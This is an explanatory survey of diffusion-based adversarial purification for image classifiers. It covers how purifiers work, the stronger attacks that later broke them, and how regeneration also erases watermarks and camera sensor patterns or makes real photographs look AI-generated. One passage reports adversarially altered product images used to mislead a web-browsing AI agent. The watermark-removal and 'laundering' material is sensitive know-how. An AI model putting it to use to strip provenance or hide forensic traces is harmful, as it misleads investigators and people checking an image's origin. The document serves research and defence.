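# What generative purification removes besides attacks: watermarks, provenance, tampering traces and real anomalies

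## Regeneration and the signals an input can carry

Generative purification defends machine-learning systems against inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to cause an error. A generative model, which has learned to produce realistic images, text or sound, rebuilds every input before another model processes it, and the rebuilding removes the attacker's changes. *Regeneration* means replacing an input with a generative model's own version of it, for any purpose, and *purification* is regeneration used for defence.

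Suppose a news agency publishes a photograph of an ambulance with an invisible watermark, a hidden pattern that the agency's software can later recognise. The camera's sensor has also left a faint pattern in the image, and an attacker adds a third that would make an image classifier label the ambulance as something else. The classifier's operator runs the image through a purifier first, so the classifier labels it correctly, and the picture looks unchanged to a casual viewer. But the agency's software can no longer detect the watermark, and an investigator has little left to use in matching the picture to a camera. Both losses are permanent if the operator keeps only the purified copy.

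The photograph is imaginary, but each step in its story has been measured. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a purifier called DiffPure and tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Under attacks computed against the classifier alone, the classifier got 0% of the pictures right without the purifier and 67% with it. An attacker who takes the purifier into account does considerably better. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023) used the same diffusion model to purify watermarked images. Its score is the probability that a detector ranks a watermarked image above an unmarked one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a watermark called DwtDct, the score after purification was 0.55 at a noise setting slightly below the one Nie and colleagues used on ImageNet,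 and 0.54 at a setting slightly above it.

The evidence on cameras comes from a gentler process. In *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content*, Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024) passed photographs through an image generator's encoder and decoder without adding noise. The accuracy of a program that identifies which camera model took a picture fell from 96% to between 39% and 57%, depending on the generator's version. Guessing among the 28 camera models in the test would be right less than 4% of the time, so a good part of the camera's trace survived.

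### The models involved

A neural classifier is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an image's pixel values into a score for each label. Training on labelled examples adjusts millions of numbers in that chain until the right label gets a high score. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, three per pixel, and the scores depend on all of them and on patterns among them too faint for a person to notice. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. The attacker works out which way to move each value to lower the right label's score, then moves them all slightly. In the ImageNet tests, no value moved by more than 4/255 of the full brightness range.

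An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a much shorter code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. They are trained together to make the output close to the input. Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators used in much of this research, has an autoencoder that shrinks an image eightfold along each side. The code is too small to record every pixel's random grain, so it keeps the shapes, colours and coarser textures, and the decoder fills in the rest with a smoother guess.

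A diffusion model learns to estimate clean images from copies with random noise added, in amounts from slight to nearly total. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. DiffPure regenerates an existing image by adding some noise to it and having the model remove that noise. The amount added is the *noise level*, written σ or t\*. At t\* = 0 the image is unchanged, and at t\* = 1 almost nothing of it remains. The more noise is added, the more the model has to fill in from its *prior*, its learned estimate of which inputs are likely.

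### Who put each signal there, and who needs it

Here, a signal is anything in an input that someone could use to learn something. Faint signals come from very different sources.

Adversarial perturbations and invisible watermarks are both added to images deliberately. Only the attacker wants the perturbation, but a watermark's owner needs it, as does a platform that wants to know whether a picture came from an image generator. Most invisible watermarks consist of small pixel changes. A *semantic watermark* is instead part of the image's content or layout, so the marked picture is a different picture from the start.

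The best-known trace that a camera unintentionally leaves in its pictures is photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU). Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, explain that tiny manufacturing flaws make each pixel of a sensor read the incoming light slightly too high or too low, by a factor that stays the same from one picture to the next. Investigators recover this pattern by denoising a set of pictures from one camera and combining what the denoiser removed. Phones now process their pictures so heavily that the method has become less dependable. On 30 recent phones, Loison and colleagues found that the standard matching scores for the right phone overlapped substantially with those for wrong phones of the same model. Subtracting the average score of the wrong phones improved the matches, which suggests that the individual fingerprint is still present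 under a pattern that all phones of a model share.

*Forensic trace* is the general term for statistical patterns of this kind, whether left by a camera, an edit or a generator, and forgers leave theirs by accident. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (Tailanián, Gardella and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps from sensor to stored file as leaving a kind of natural watermark across the whole picture. Tampering disturbs this watermark in one place, and some detectors look for the disturbance. Others look for repetition. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes a 2004 method by Popescu and Farid that cuts an image into small blocks and sorts them, so that a patch copied to cover up a person ends up next to the matching original in the list. Tailanián and colleagues also point out that a forgery closely resembles an adversarial attack, because both disrupt the picture's traces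 in ways the naked eye misses. This resemblance led them to try hiding forgeries with a purifier.

The last kind of signal is a real but rare detail, such as a hairline crack in a weld or a small lesion on a scan. It comes from the scene itself rather than being added to the file, and it is often the reason someone took the picture.

A common measure of the size of a change is the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack that shifts all 196,608 of them by the full 4/255 has size √196,608 × 4/255, or about 7.0. Saberi and colleagues measured four subtle watermarks, apparently on the same scale, and got averages between 4.2 and 7.3. A rare detail, such as a crack one pixel wide and fifty pixels long that is darker than its surroundings by 0.3 in all three colour channels, would have size √(50 × 3 × 0.3²),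 or about 3.7.

| Signal | Who put it there | Who needs it | Size (ℓ2) | Visible to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | An attacker | Only the attacker | Up to about 7 | No |
| Subtle watermark | The owner, or a generator's operator | Anyone checking origin | 4.2 to 7.3 | No |
| Semantic watermark (Tree-Ring) | A generator's operator | Anyone checking origin | About 118 | Not as a mark |
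| Camera's sensor pattern | Flaws in the sensor | Investigators | No figure on this scale | No |
| Forger's trace | A forger, by accident | Investigators | Depends on the edit | Usually not |
| Thin crack (worked example) | The scene itself | Whoever acts on the picture | About 3.7 | If one looks for it |

The ℓ2 distances for the attack, the subtle watermarks and the crack are all within a factor of two of each other, so no size threshold could remove the attack and spare the others. The ℓ2 distance is a crude measure because it ignores the location and shape of the change. Tree-Ring's distance is enormous because its watermark changes the image's composition, without leaving a visible blemish. A diffusion model does not apply a size threshold, but its prior still treats many of these signals alike.

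### Erased, altered, invented

Regeneration can do three things to a signal, and they call for different precautions.

Regeneration can *erase* a signal, so that the people who need it can no longer recover it, as with the DwtDct watermark. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) gives another example from inpainting, in which a generator fills in a region that the user has masked out. Inpainting with Stable Diffusion destroyed the sensor pattern across the picture, and pasting the original pixels back outside the mask restored it there exactly. The degree of erasure can depend on the noise setting. In tests by Saberi and colleagues, the WatermarkDM watermark scored 0.88 at the lower setting and 0.64 at the higher one, so the same filter can leave a mark usable or nearly useless.

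Regeneration can *alter* a signal without removing it. Nebioglu and colleagues show a portrait in which the mask covered only the nose, but the area around the eye was also distorted because the autoencoder re-renders the whole image. They estimate that the autoencoder pass alone accounts for 97% of the change in the frequency spectrum of the unedited background. Adding noise makes the problem worse. *Disentangle and Drop* (2026), a study of watermark removal, warns that strong diffusion may modify details unrelated to the watermark. For anyone who measures things in images, alteration is arguably more dangerous than removal, because a lesion whose edge has moved can still be measured, and the measurement will be wrong, whereas a missing watermark at least gives the result "no watermark found".

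Regeneration can also add a signal that the input never had. Nebioglu and colleagues passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, changed nothing else, and gave them to a detector of AI-generated images. The detector flagged 1% of the photographs as fake before the pass and 91% after it. Three other detectors flagged between 61% and 94% of the processed photographs. The pictures still showed real scenes, but the autoencoder had added the statistical signature of a generator. Investigators use the term *laundering* for passing a real image through a generative model's encoder and decoder, which removes its original traces and makes it look synthetic. Mandelli and colleagues worry that an investigator who trusts the detector may mistake photographic evidence of real abuse for a computer-generated picture and give it less attention.

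A single pass through an autoencoder can remove an image's sensor pattern, shift an eyelid and add a generator's signature. The person who ran it may not have wanted any of these changes.

### Silent loss

*Silent loss* is the removal of a signal with no evidence in the output or the system's records to show a later reader that it happened. Those records could include a log entry, a flag on the file or a stored copy of the original. An operator can therefore keep a loss from being silent without changing the purifier, by recording that it ran and which inputs it processed.

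Regeneration often leaves traces even when its output looks clean. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) tested current watermark removal methods against forensic detectors built to recognise each method. Of 750 outputs, only one had lost the watermark, kept acceptable quality and escaped the detector. This result should temper any claim that regeneration leaves no trace, but it depends on having a detector made for the particular attack and a reason to run it. An archivist who opens a purified photograph five years later has neither, and so can't tell it from a photograph that never had a watermark.

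### Systems that regenerate their inputs

Purifiers regenerate inputs as a defence, usually before a classifier receives them, and few people look at what passes through. Text paraphrasers similarly use a model to rewrite a prompt or document in other words, which can disrupt adversarial phrasing but also a watermark encoded in the choice of words. Learned compressors store a short code instead of the pixels and rebuild the image whenever someone opens it, so every viewer sees a regenerated picture.

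Image editors may be the most common case, and their users rarely think about hidden signals. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) focuses on watermarks that disappear during standard editing, when nobody is trying to remove them. How much of an image an editor regenerates depends partly on its design. Nebioglu and colleagues found that several widely used tools, including Photoshop's Generative Fill, can keep the original background and generate pixels only in the region the user selected.

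Scan reconstruction turns a medical scanner's incomplete measurements into a full image, using a learned prior to fill the gaps. No earlier image exists to go back to, only the raw measurements, if the hospital has kept them.

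## How diffusion purification works and how well it defends

Researchers tried several kinds of generative model as purifiers before diffusion models became the usual choice. Defense-GAN (2018) replaces each input with a similar image from a generative adversarial network, whose generator is trained against a second network that detects fakes. PixelDefend (2018) uses an autoregressive model, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, to shift improbable pixels towards likelier values. Later energy-based purifiers use a network that assigns lower energy to realistic images, and they move the input towards lower energy in small, partly random steps.

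These early purifiers gave uneven protection. Nie and colleagues compared several on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Researchers report clean accuracy, the share of unattacked pictures that the classifier labels correctly after purification, and robust accuracy, the same share for attacked pictures. Robust accuracy was 9% for PixelDefend, 55% for an energy-based model and 70% for a related method by Yoon and colleagues, compared with 81% for DiffPure. The attack in that comparison used only a rough approximation of each purifier, and stronger attacks later lowered these figures.

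### From noise back to an image

DiffPure begins by adding noise to the input image x:

x(t\*) = √α(t\*)·x + √(1−α(t\*))·ε

Here ε is fresh random noise, and α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds) falls from 1 towards 0 as t goes from 0 to 1. The noise rate β rises steadily, usually from 0.1 to 20.

At t\* = 0.15, the setting Nie and colleagues chose for ImageNet, √α is about 0.89 and √(1−α) about 0.46. With pixel values running from −1 to 1, each value shrinks to 89% of its size and then receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.46. An attack of 4/255 moves a pixel by 0.031 on this scale, or 0.028 after the shrinking, so the noise is roughly seventeen times as large. However, the attack persists in the noised image, because the formula shrinks the picture and the perturbation by the same factor. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raises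 this objection to DiffPure.

The reverse process then removes the noise. A neural network s_θ(x, t) estimates the *score*, the direction in which a noisy image would become more probable. The purifier starts at t\* and works back to 0 in many small steps, each of which follows

dx̂ = −½β(t)[x̂ + 2s_θ(x̂, t)]dt + √β(t)·dw̄

where dt is a small negative step in time and dw̄ is a little more random noise. Because dt is negative, each step moves the image along the score and undoes some of the earlier shrinking. The extra noise turns out to matter a great deal. When Nie and colleagues used the same diffusion model with a version of the reverse process that adds no noise, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 40% instead of 71%.

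Finally, the purifier passes only the finished image x̂(0) to an ordinary classifier. The classifier needs no retraining, which is purification's main practical advantage over *adversarial training*, where developers train the classifier on attacked images. Purifying the same input twice gives slightly different images and occasionally different labels.

### How much noise to add

Nie and colleagues derived a limit on how far the purified image can end up from the clean original. If the score network's output never exceeds C_s/2 in size, then with probability at least 1 − δ

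‖x̂(0) − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^{2γ(t\*)} − 1)·C_δ + γ(t\*)·C_s

Here x is the clean image, ε_a is the attacker's perturbation, and γ(t\*) is half the total noise rate accumulated up to t\*. The constant C_δ depends on the number of pixel values d and on the chosen confidence: C_δ = √(2d + 4√(d·log(1/δ)) + 4·log(1/δ)). The second term allows for the random noise, and the third for how far the model's prior shifts the image. Both grow with t\*, which is the formal argument against adding too much noise.

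For a 256 by 256 colour image at t\* = 0.15, with 95% confidence and pixel values from −1 to 1, the attack term in the bound is about 14 and the noise term about 327. For comparison, no image on that scale is more than 443 from a uniform mid-grey image. The theorem therefore allows changes more than twenty times the size of the attack. Real outputs still look like their inputs, so they must stay much closer than that, but the bound does not guarantee that any particular faint detail survives.

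The bound also never falls below ‖ε_a‖. At t\* = 0 the distance equals the size of the attack, so by this bound alone it would be best to add no noise. The reasons for adding noise come from experiments and from a separate theorem, which shows that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as noise increases.

In those experiments, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell steadily as t\* rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at a t\* between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a stronger attack and found the peak at about 0.2. Light noise defends less well partly because the purifier runs for fewer steps, which makes it easier for an attacker to compute gradients through it (*DiffAttack*, 2023). Heavy noise can remove details that define the class or let the image drift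 into the wrong category, as Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) explain in *TARO*.

The right amount of noise also depends on the classification task. For large portraits under a stronger attack, Nie and colleagues went up to t\* = 0.5. On the usual noise schedule, √α is then only 0.28, so the noised portrait keeps just over a quarter of its original contrast, and the noise is more than three times as strong as what remains. The diffusion model must therefore have supplied much of each purified face. The task was to detect glasses, and the classifier was still right for 94% of unattacked portraits.

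### Guidance towards the input

Heavy noise makes an attack less likely to survive, but it also makes the output harder to predict. Guided purifiers try to avoid this trade-off by pulling the image towards the input as it forms. At each reverse step, the purifier estimates the finished image x̂_t, measures its distance d from the input, and adds a correction of −R_t·∇d(x̂_t, x_input), where R_t sets the strength of the pull. GDMP, from 2022, was an early guided purifier. The later MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance.

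The purifier has no clean image to guide it, only the input, so if someone has attacked the input, the perturbation is part of the target. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDMP can rebuild the perturbation for this reason. NADD also pulls the image towards the input, and when Nguyen and colleagues continued the pull to the end of the reverse process, robust accuracy dropped to almost zero.

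Lee and Kim tested GDMP on CIFAR-10 with and without guidance. Without guidance, its clean accuracy was 87.7% and its robust accuracy 38.4%. Guidance by squared pixel differences raised clean accuracy to 90.0% but cut robust accuracy to 24.1%. Guidance by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that tracks local patterns more closely, gave 93.8% clean accuracy and 6.9% robust accuracy. Reproducing the input more faithfully also preserved more of the attack.

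In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) say it is a misunderstanding that guidance weakens the defence. They argue that guided and unguided purifiers perform best under different settings, and that guidance is necessary once the noise is heavy. But they found that guidance combined with the least random way of running the reverse process did worse than no guidance, and suspect that accurate guidance made the purifier easier to attack. Their own method applies guidance only at every second step.

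Guidance based on pixel distance does not distinguish an attack from a watermark, so it should tend to restore both. The watermark's owner might welcome this, but the operator who installed the purifier to remove attacks would not.

### How the 2022 results fared

DiffPure looked like a clear advance when it appeared. Against attacks designed with the purifier in mind, Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, versus 65.2% for the best comparable adversarially trained classifier. On ImageNet they reported between 41% and 44%, depending on the classifier, versus 36% to 39% for adversarial training. DiffPure also worked against various types of attack. A classifier trained against one type of perturbation kept 49% accuracy against that type but only 5% against attacks that bend the image slightly. DiffPure scored 70% and 55% on the same two tests.

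These results depended on how well the attack worked. An attacker calculates a gradient to find how to change each pixel, but doing this through a purifier with a hundred or more steps takes more memory than most graphics processors have. Nie and colleagues used a memory-saving approximation, and its errors made the attack weaker than it should have been.

Lee and Kim replaced the approximation with an exact calculation through a shortened version of the purifier. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.4% to 46.8% under the same type of attack, and GDMP's fell to 24.1%, compared with 75.6% under an older attack. They also tested a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, a combination Nie and colleagues had recommended. One such classifier scored 69.0% alone, 58.2% behind a purifier at t\* = 0.1, and 53.0% at t\* = 0.2, so adding the purifier made the system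 easier to attack.

Later tests with full gradients agree with the lower figure. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.8% for DiffPure. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) reports 45.7% when each attacked image is purified once and 42.8% when results are averaged over fifty purifications.

### Resubmission and DiffBreak

Randomness also makes a purifier's defense harder to measure. The same attacked picture may fail on one run and succeed on the next, so a single trial shows little about what a persistent attacker could achieve. If a purifier stops a given picture nine times out of ten, an attacker who submits it ten times has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) raised this problem in *DiffHammer*, and Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) took it up in *DiffBreak*, which appeared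 at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

Kassis and colleagues first corrected several errors in how earlier studies had calculated gradients. The score network is itself a neural network that responds to its input, so an attacker with correct gradients can steer it into producing an image that the classifier gets wrong. Kassis and colleagues therefore argue against the standard explanation of purification, which holds that the purifier always returns a natural image and that an attacker can only try to get a perturbation through it.

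Kassis and colleagues ran their main test on 256 CIFAR-10 images and purified each attacked image ten times. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 17.2% when a single failure among the ten counted as a successful attack, and 39.5% when the system took a majority vote over the ten purified copies. GDMP scored 7.0% and 16.8% on the same two measures. MimicDiffusion scored 2.7% and 25.8%, down from the more than 92% its developers had reported, because the original tests had not calculated the gradient through the guidance.

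Kassis and colleagues then tried smoother perturbations that change neighbouring pixels together, limiting the perceptual difference instead of the change to each pixel. They adapted this attack from UnMarker, a tool for removing watermarks. Against it, DiffPure's robust accuracy was at most 3.1% on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet, even with majority voting. The table lists the CIFAR-10 results for DiffPure.

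| Test | What the attacker could do | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Use approximate gradients | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Calculate through a shortened purifier | 46.8% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | Use full gradients | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Use full gradients, against an average of fifty purifications | 42.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Use full gradients, against a majority vote of ten | 39.5% |
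| Kassis and colleagues | Use full gradients and succeed if any of ten purifications fails | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Make smooth changes, against a majority vote | 2.7% to 3.1% |

The classifiers differ slightly between rows, so gaps of a few points mean little. The drop to 17.2% is more contentious, because Du and colleagues argue that counting the first failed purification overstates an attack's success. They think evaluators should treat the defended classifier as an average over many runs. The appropriate count seems to depend on the system. A login page can lock an account after a few attempts, whereas a spammer can usually send the same picture repeatedly. This dispute doesn't apply to the smooth attack, which also defeats the majority vote.

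All these attackers know the purifier in detail. Purification still works fairly well against attackers who don't, as the 67% on ImageNet under attacks on the classifier alone suggests. But an operator who counts on this is relying on the purifier's details staying secret, as well as on the purifier itself.

Some of the remaining protection may not come from removing the perturbation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes it mainly to randomness, which keeps the attacker from finding an effective direction. When the attacker knew the random numbers in advance, the purifiers showed little ability to clean the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found a compatible result. Purification rarely restored the original response and more often smoothed or redirected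 the perturbation, which can leave part of an attack in place. Diffusion purifiers also made strong, structured changes to clean images.

### Proposals from 2026

NADD tries to make much heavier noise usable. Its correction pulls the image towards a random point near the input rather than the input itself, at a distance between κ_min and κ_max. The maximum keeps the picture recognisable, and the minimum is meant to stop the purifier from reproducing the attack. The pull weakens as the noise decreases and stops before the end. NADD therefore aims to change every image by at least a minimum amount, attacked or not.

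NADD's clearest improvement is speed. Nguyen and colleagues measured 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on one high-end processor, against 4.13 seconds for DiffPure and 46.98 seconds for an improved purifier by Lee and Kim that runs eight rounds. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 76.2%, about five points above both. Robust accuracy was 44.2%, which Nguyen and colleagues present as a record, against 42.2% for Lee and Kim. That lead is doubtful because Lee and Kim tested against a different attack, which they had found more effective against purifiers. On CIFAR-10, under the same attack, NADD scored 59.5%, compared with 55.8% for Lee and Kim's purifier and 66.0% for a good adversarially trained classifier.

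TARO, the purifier that Wesego and Rooshenas propose, adjusts the image gradually instead of running the reverse process once. At each step it makes a coarse estimate u_c of the clean image from a heavily noised copy and a fine estimate u_f from a lightly noised one, then moves the image towards u_c + γ(u_f − u_c). The coarse estimate carries less of the attack, and the fine one restores detail. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82% with γ at 0.5, halfway between the two estimates, and 93% with γ at 1.5. So even a classifier with only ten labels depends noticeably on detail that heavy noise removes.

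The best version's reported robust accuracy is 88.6%, much higher than NADD's. Under DiffBreak's smooth attack, a variant that also uses a model trained on examples of attacks scored 90.1%, while a DiffPure variant scored zero. These results call for caution, partly because the smooth attack test covered only 64 images. Also, when Wesego and Rooshenas attacked the full purification process instead of a one-step approximation, the score for a version without the extra model fell from 88.3% to 71.1%, although the version with it stayed at 87.5%.

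*Keep It Real* (2025) notes that defences often seem stronger than they are when they have not been tested against attacks tailored to them. It criticises Lee and Kim for testing their improved purifier only with the attack that had broken DiffPure. TARO's developers did test it against tailored attacks, but outsiders have broken many defences whose developers had done the same, including DiffPure.

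Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purification on an AI agent that looks at web pages and acts on them, rather than on a classifier. The agent had to choose the right product from five on a shop page, and the attacker visibly altered the photograph of a wrong one but left it recognisable. Across 60 pages, the agent chose correctly 85% of the time behind a diffusion purifier and at most 40% behind simple filters such as JPEG compression, which were set to harm clean pages no more than the purifier did. In this comparison the attacker knew the agent's model but not the purifier, so the result is little evidence of how well purification defends against the kind of attacker in DiffBreak.

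### What the accuracy figures leave out

Almost all these numbers measure how often one classifier gave the right label, usually on a few hundred test pictures. Even by this measure, purification makes results worse for ordinary users. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Wesego and Rooshenas, the classifier labelled 94.8% of clean pictures correctly without a defence and 91.4% with DiffPure.

Purification can remove much of an image's content without changing its label. Nguyen and colleagues used increasing amounts of noise to purify an image of a panda holding a stick of bamboo. The diffusion model behind DiffPure began to lose the stick at σ = 4, roughly eight times the noise in DiffPure's ImageNet setting, but the panda stayed recognisable until σ reached 16. Accuracy depends only on the label, so losing the bamboo does not lower it, and neither would losing a watermark or a sensor pattern.

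The gap matters more when purifiers are used for other tasks, such as filtering images for a defect detector or a fake-image detector, because both rely on fine detail. Nguyen and colleagues suggest NADD for medical imaging, though they tested it only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Dai and colleagues are more explicit about losing fine detail. Their purifier deliberately discards it along with the perturbation, keeps the shapes, and uses a diffusion model to fill in new detail learned from clean pictures.

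Lin and colleagues ran one test in which the answer depends on a few strokes of lettering. They asked the agent 250 questions about text in unattacked photographs. Accuracy fell by 35.7 percentage points when they shrank each photograph to the diffusion model's usual 256 by 256 pixels before purifying it. When they purified it at full size, in overlapping tiles, accuracy fell by 10.8 points if they scored each purified copy separately and by 4.0 if they chose the answer by a vote across twenty copies. Some of the text differed between copies, so a system that keeps only one may store the wrong words.

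## Why the filter cannot tell an attack from other small signals

A perturbation is adversarial only in relation to a particular classifier. The same faint pattern might fool one network, have no effect on another, and carry a watermark that a third program can read. Developers train a diffusion purifier separately from both the attacks and the classifier, as Nie and colleagues explain, so it has no information about any of these programs. Whether it removes a change depends only on the size of the change relative to the added noise and the probability of the resulting picture under the prior, regardless of why someone made the change.

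### Noise makes any two sets of pictures more alike

The standard argument for purification starts from two probability distributions, p for clean images and q for attacked ones. Adding noise up to time t turns them into p_t and q_t. Nie and colleagues measure the gap between them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL(p_t‖q_t), which is the average strength of the evidence that a picture drawn from p_t gives against q_t. They prove that

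∂D_KL(p_t‖q_t)/∂t = −½β(t)·D_F(p_t‖q_t) ≤ 0

D_F is the average squared difference between the two distributions' scores, so it cannot be negative, and the noise rate β(t) is positive. The divergence therefore falls as noise accumulates, as long as the two distributions differ.

The proof assumes that both distributions are smooth and die away quickly at extreme pixel values. It does not require q to come from an attacker, so it also holds if q is a set of watermarked photographs, pictures from one particular phone, or X-rays with a hairline fracture. It even holds when p is pictures of cats and q is pictures of dogs, which is why Nguyen and colleagues warn that too much noise also removes a picture's overall meaning.

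The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its speed, which we can calculate for a single picture and an altered copy of it. Dividing the noised image by √α leaves the original picture plus noise with standard deviation σ = √((1−α)/α). The picture and its copy become two Gaussian distributions with standard deviation σ and centres Δ apart, where Δ is the ℓ2 size of the alteration. The divergence between them is Δ²/(2σ²). This doesn't depend on the alteration's shape, location or purpose, so an attack and a watermark of equal size are equally hard to find in the noise.

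Convergence explains only part of why purification works. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that purified images are generally further from the clean originals than the attacked images were, and that closer agreement between the two distributions explains little of the difference in robustness between diffusion models. With the purifier's random numbers held fixed, robustness depended mainly on how strongly the model compressed the space of images, mapping different inputs to nearly the same output. This compression should be at least as bad for a watermark as convergence is.

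### Rebuilding cannot restore what the noise destroyed

A purified image looks sharp, but the reverse process has not recovered the detail that the noise covered. By the *data-processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory, no computation on the noised image alone can make two possible originals easier to tell apart than they already are from that image.

Suppose a detector could pick out watermarked pictures after purification with fewer errors than any detector working on the noised pictures. Running the purifier on a noised picture and applying that detector to the output would then detect watermarks in noised pictures with fewer errors than the best possible detector for them, which is a contradiction.

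Saberi and colleagues use this argument to bound the errors of watermark detectors, and they point out that it holds for any denoiser. A better diffusion model would make more convincing pictures from the same noise, but they could not contain more information about the original. It could even cause more information to be lost, because it lets the operator add more noise before the output starts to look wrong.

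The inequality applies only if the purifier gets all its information about the input from the noised image, so it does not cover guided purifiers.

### The detection limit

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, turned the argument into a limit on every possible detector. If the detector raises a false alarm on a share ε₁ of unmarked pictures, then after regeneration it misses at least this share of marked ones:

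Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε₁) − LΔ/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Δ is the size of the mark. L accounts for purifiers that encode the picture before adding noise. It is 2 if the encoder doubles the distance between the marked and unmarked pictures, and 1 if the purifier adds noise directly to pixels.

To derive the limit, give the detector every advantage. Let it know the exact picture with and without the mark, so that the noise is its only source of doubt. The two encoded pictures are at most LΔ apart. Only noise along the line joining them matters, because movement in any other direction is equally likely in both cases. Measured along that line in units of σ, an unmarked picture gives a reading centred on 0 and a marked one a reading centred on at most LΔ/σ, both with a spread of 1. The best test is a threshold. Placing it at Φ⁻¹(1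 − ε₁) gives the permitted false alarms, and a marked picture falls below it with at least the probability in the formula. By the data-processing inequality, rebuilding the picture cannot lower that figure. (The published proof prints σ² in several places where the theorem has σ. The derivation gives σ.)

Zhao and colleagues plot the limit for L = 1 and σ = 1.16Δ. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Δ/σ is 0.86, so the detector misses at least Φ(1.46), or about 93%, of marked pictures. A detector that raised alarms at random at the same rate would miss 99%.

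| LΔ/σ | Smallest possible share of marks missed, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.86 | 93% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.4% |

The guarantee disappears quickly as the mark grows, and real watermarks are large by this measure. At t\* = 0.15, DiffPure's ImageNet setting, σ is about 0.52 for pixel values from −1 to 1. The four subtle watermarks that Saberi and colleagues measured have sizes between 8 and 15 on that scale, so Δ/σ lies between 16 and 28. The ratio is about 27 for the largest ImageNet attack. At these ratios, a detector could miss essentially nothing under the formula. An operator would need t\* of about 0.71 to guarantee a 93% miss rate for DwtDctSvd, one of the four watermarks, and the noised picture would then keep only 8% of its contrast.

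This makes the 1.16 ratio puzzling. Zhao and colleagues list noise settings no higher than σ = 0.57 for their diffusion attack, which would imply a mark smaller than 0.5. They may have measured Δ on another scale, perhaps by averaging over pixels, whereas the theorem requires the distance over the whole image.

Yet purification at modest noise removes these watermarks in practice, as the DwtDct scores of about 0.55 showed. A faint pattern spread over 196,608 values leaves plenty of evidence in the noised image, but a detector can use it only if it has the pattern and can add up tiny contributions from every pixel. Either the denoiser discards most of that evidence, or existing detectors miss traces that a better one would find. The limit also assumes that the detector has access to the original picture, which real detectors seldom have.

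The encoder's effect is harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues expect it to shrink most marks, because it keeps what natural images have in common and drops much of the rest. For the oldest kind of watermark, which alters only the last binary digit of each pixel value, rounding gives L = 0 and removes the mark without noise. But Saberi and colleagues measured marks before and after encoding with a different autoencoder, and their averages imply an L of about 1 for DwtDct, 2 for the neural watermark RivaGAN, and nearly 7 for StegaStamp, a stronger neural watermark. Strictly, the theorem also doesn't cover a plain pass through an autoencoder, where the amount of noise depends on the picture or is zero. Laundering can still remove a camera's trace, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

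A second theorem by Zhao and colleagues helps explain why the output looks untouched. A purifier that usually reconstructs a clean picture to within some distance also usually reconstructs the watermarked copy to within the same distance of the clean picture. If it fails on the clean picture once in 10,000 attempts and σ = 1.16LΔ, its failure rate on the watermarked copy is at most about 2% under their simplified bound. Checking the quality of the output therefore gives little indication that a watermark has been removed.

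### Worked example: a direction in which pictures rarely vary

With a perfect score network and very small steps, DiffPure's reverse process would draw one image at random from all the clean images that could have produced the noised one, in proportion to each image's probability given the noised one. This is *posterior sampling*. How much of a faint signal survives it depends on the prior, and a Gaussian prior is the simplest to calculate with.

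Suppose that clean pictures vary around an average picture, with variance λ along some direction. A direction here means a pattern that one can add to a picture in any amount, such as an overall brightening or a fine checkerboard. Brightness varies a great deal between photographs, so its λ is large, while a checkerboard of single pixels has a tiny λ. After noise of variance σ², the total variance along the direction is λ + σ², and the picture itself accounts for a share λ/(λ + σ²) of it. The best estimate of the clean picture keeps exactly that share of whatever deviation from the average it finds. A change of size δ in the input therefore moves the estimate by

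δ·λ/(λ + σ²)

*An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives the general form of this result and describes the noise variance σ² as a threshold. The denoiser keeps directions in which the data's variance is much larger than σ² and removes those in which it is much smaller.

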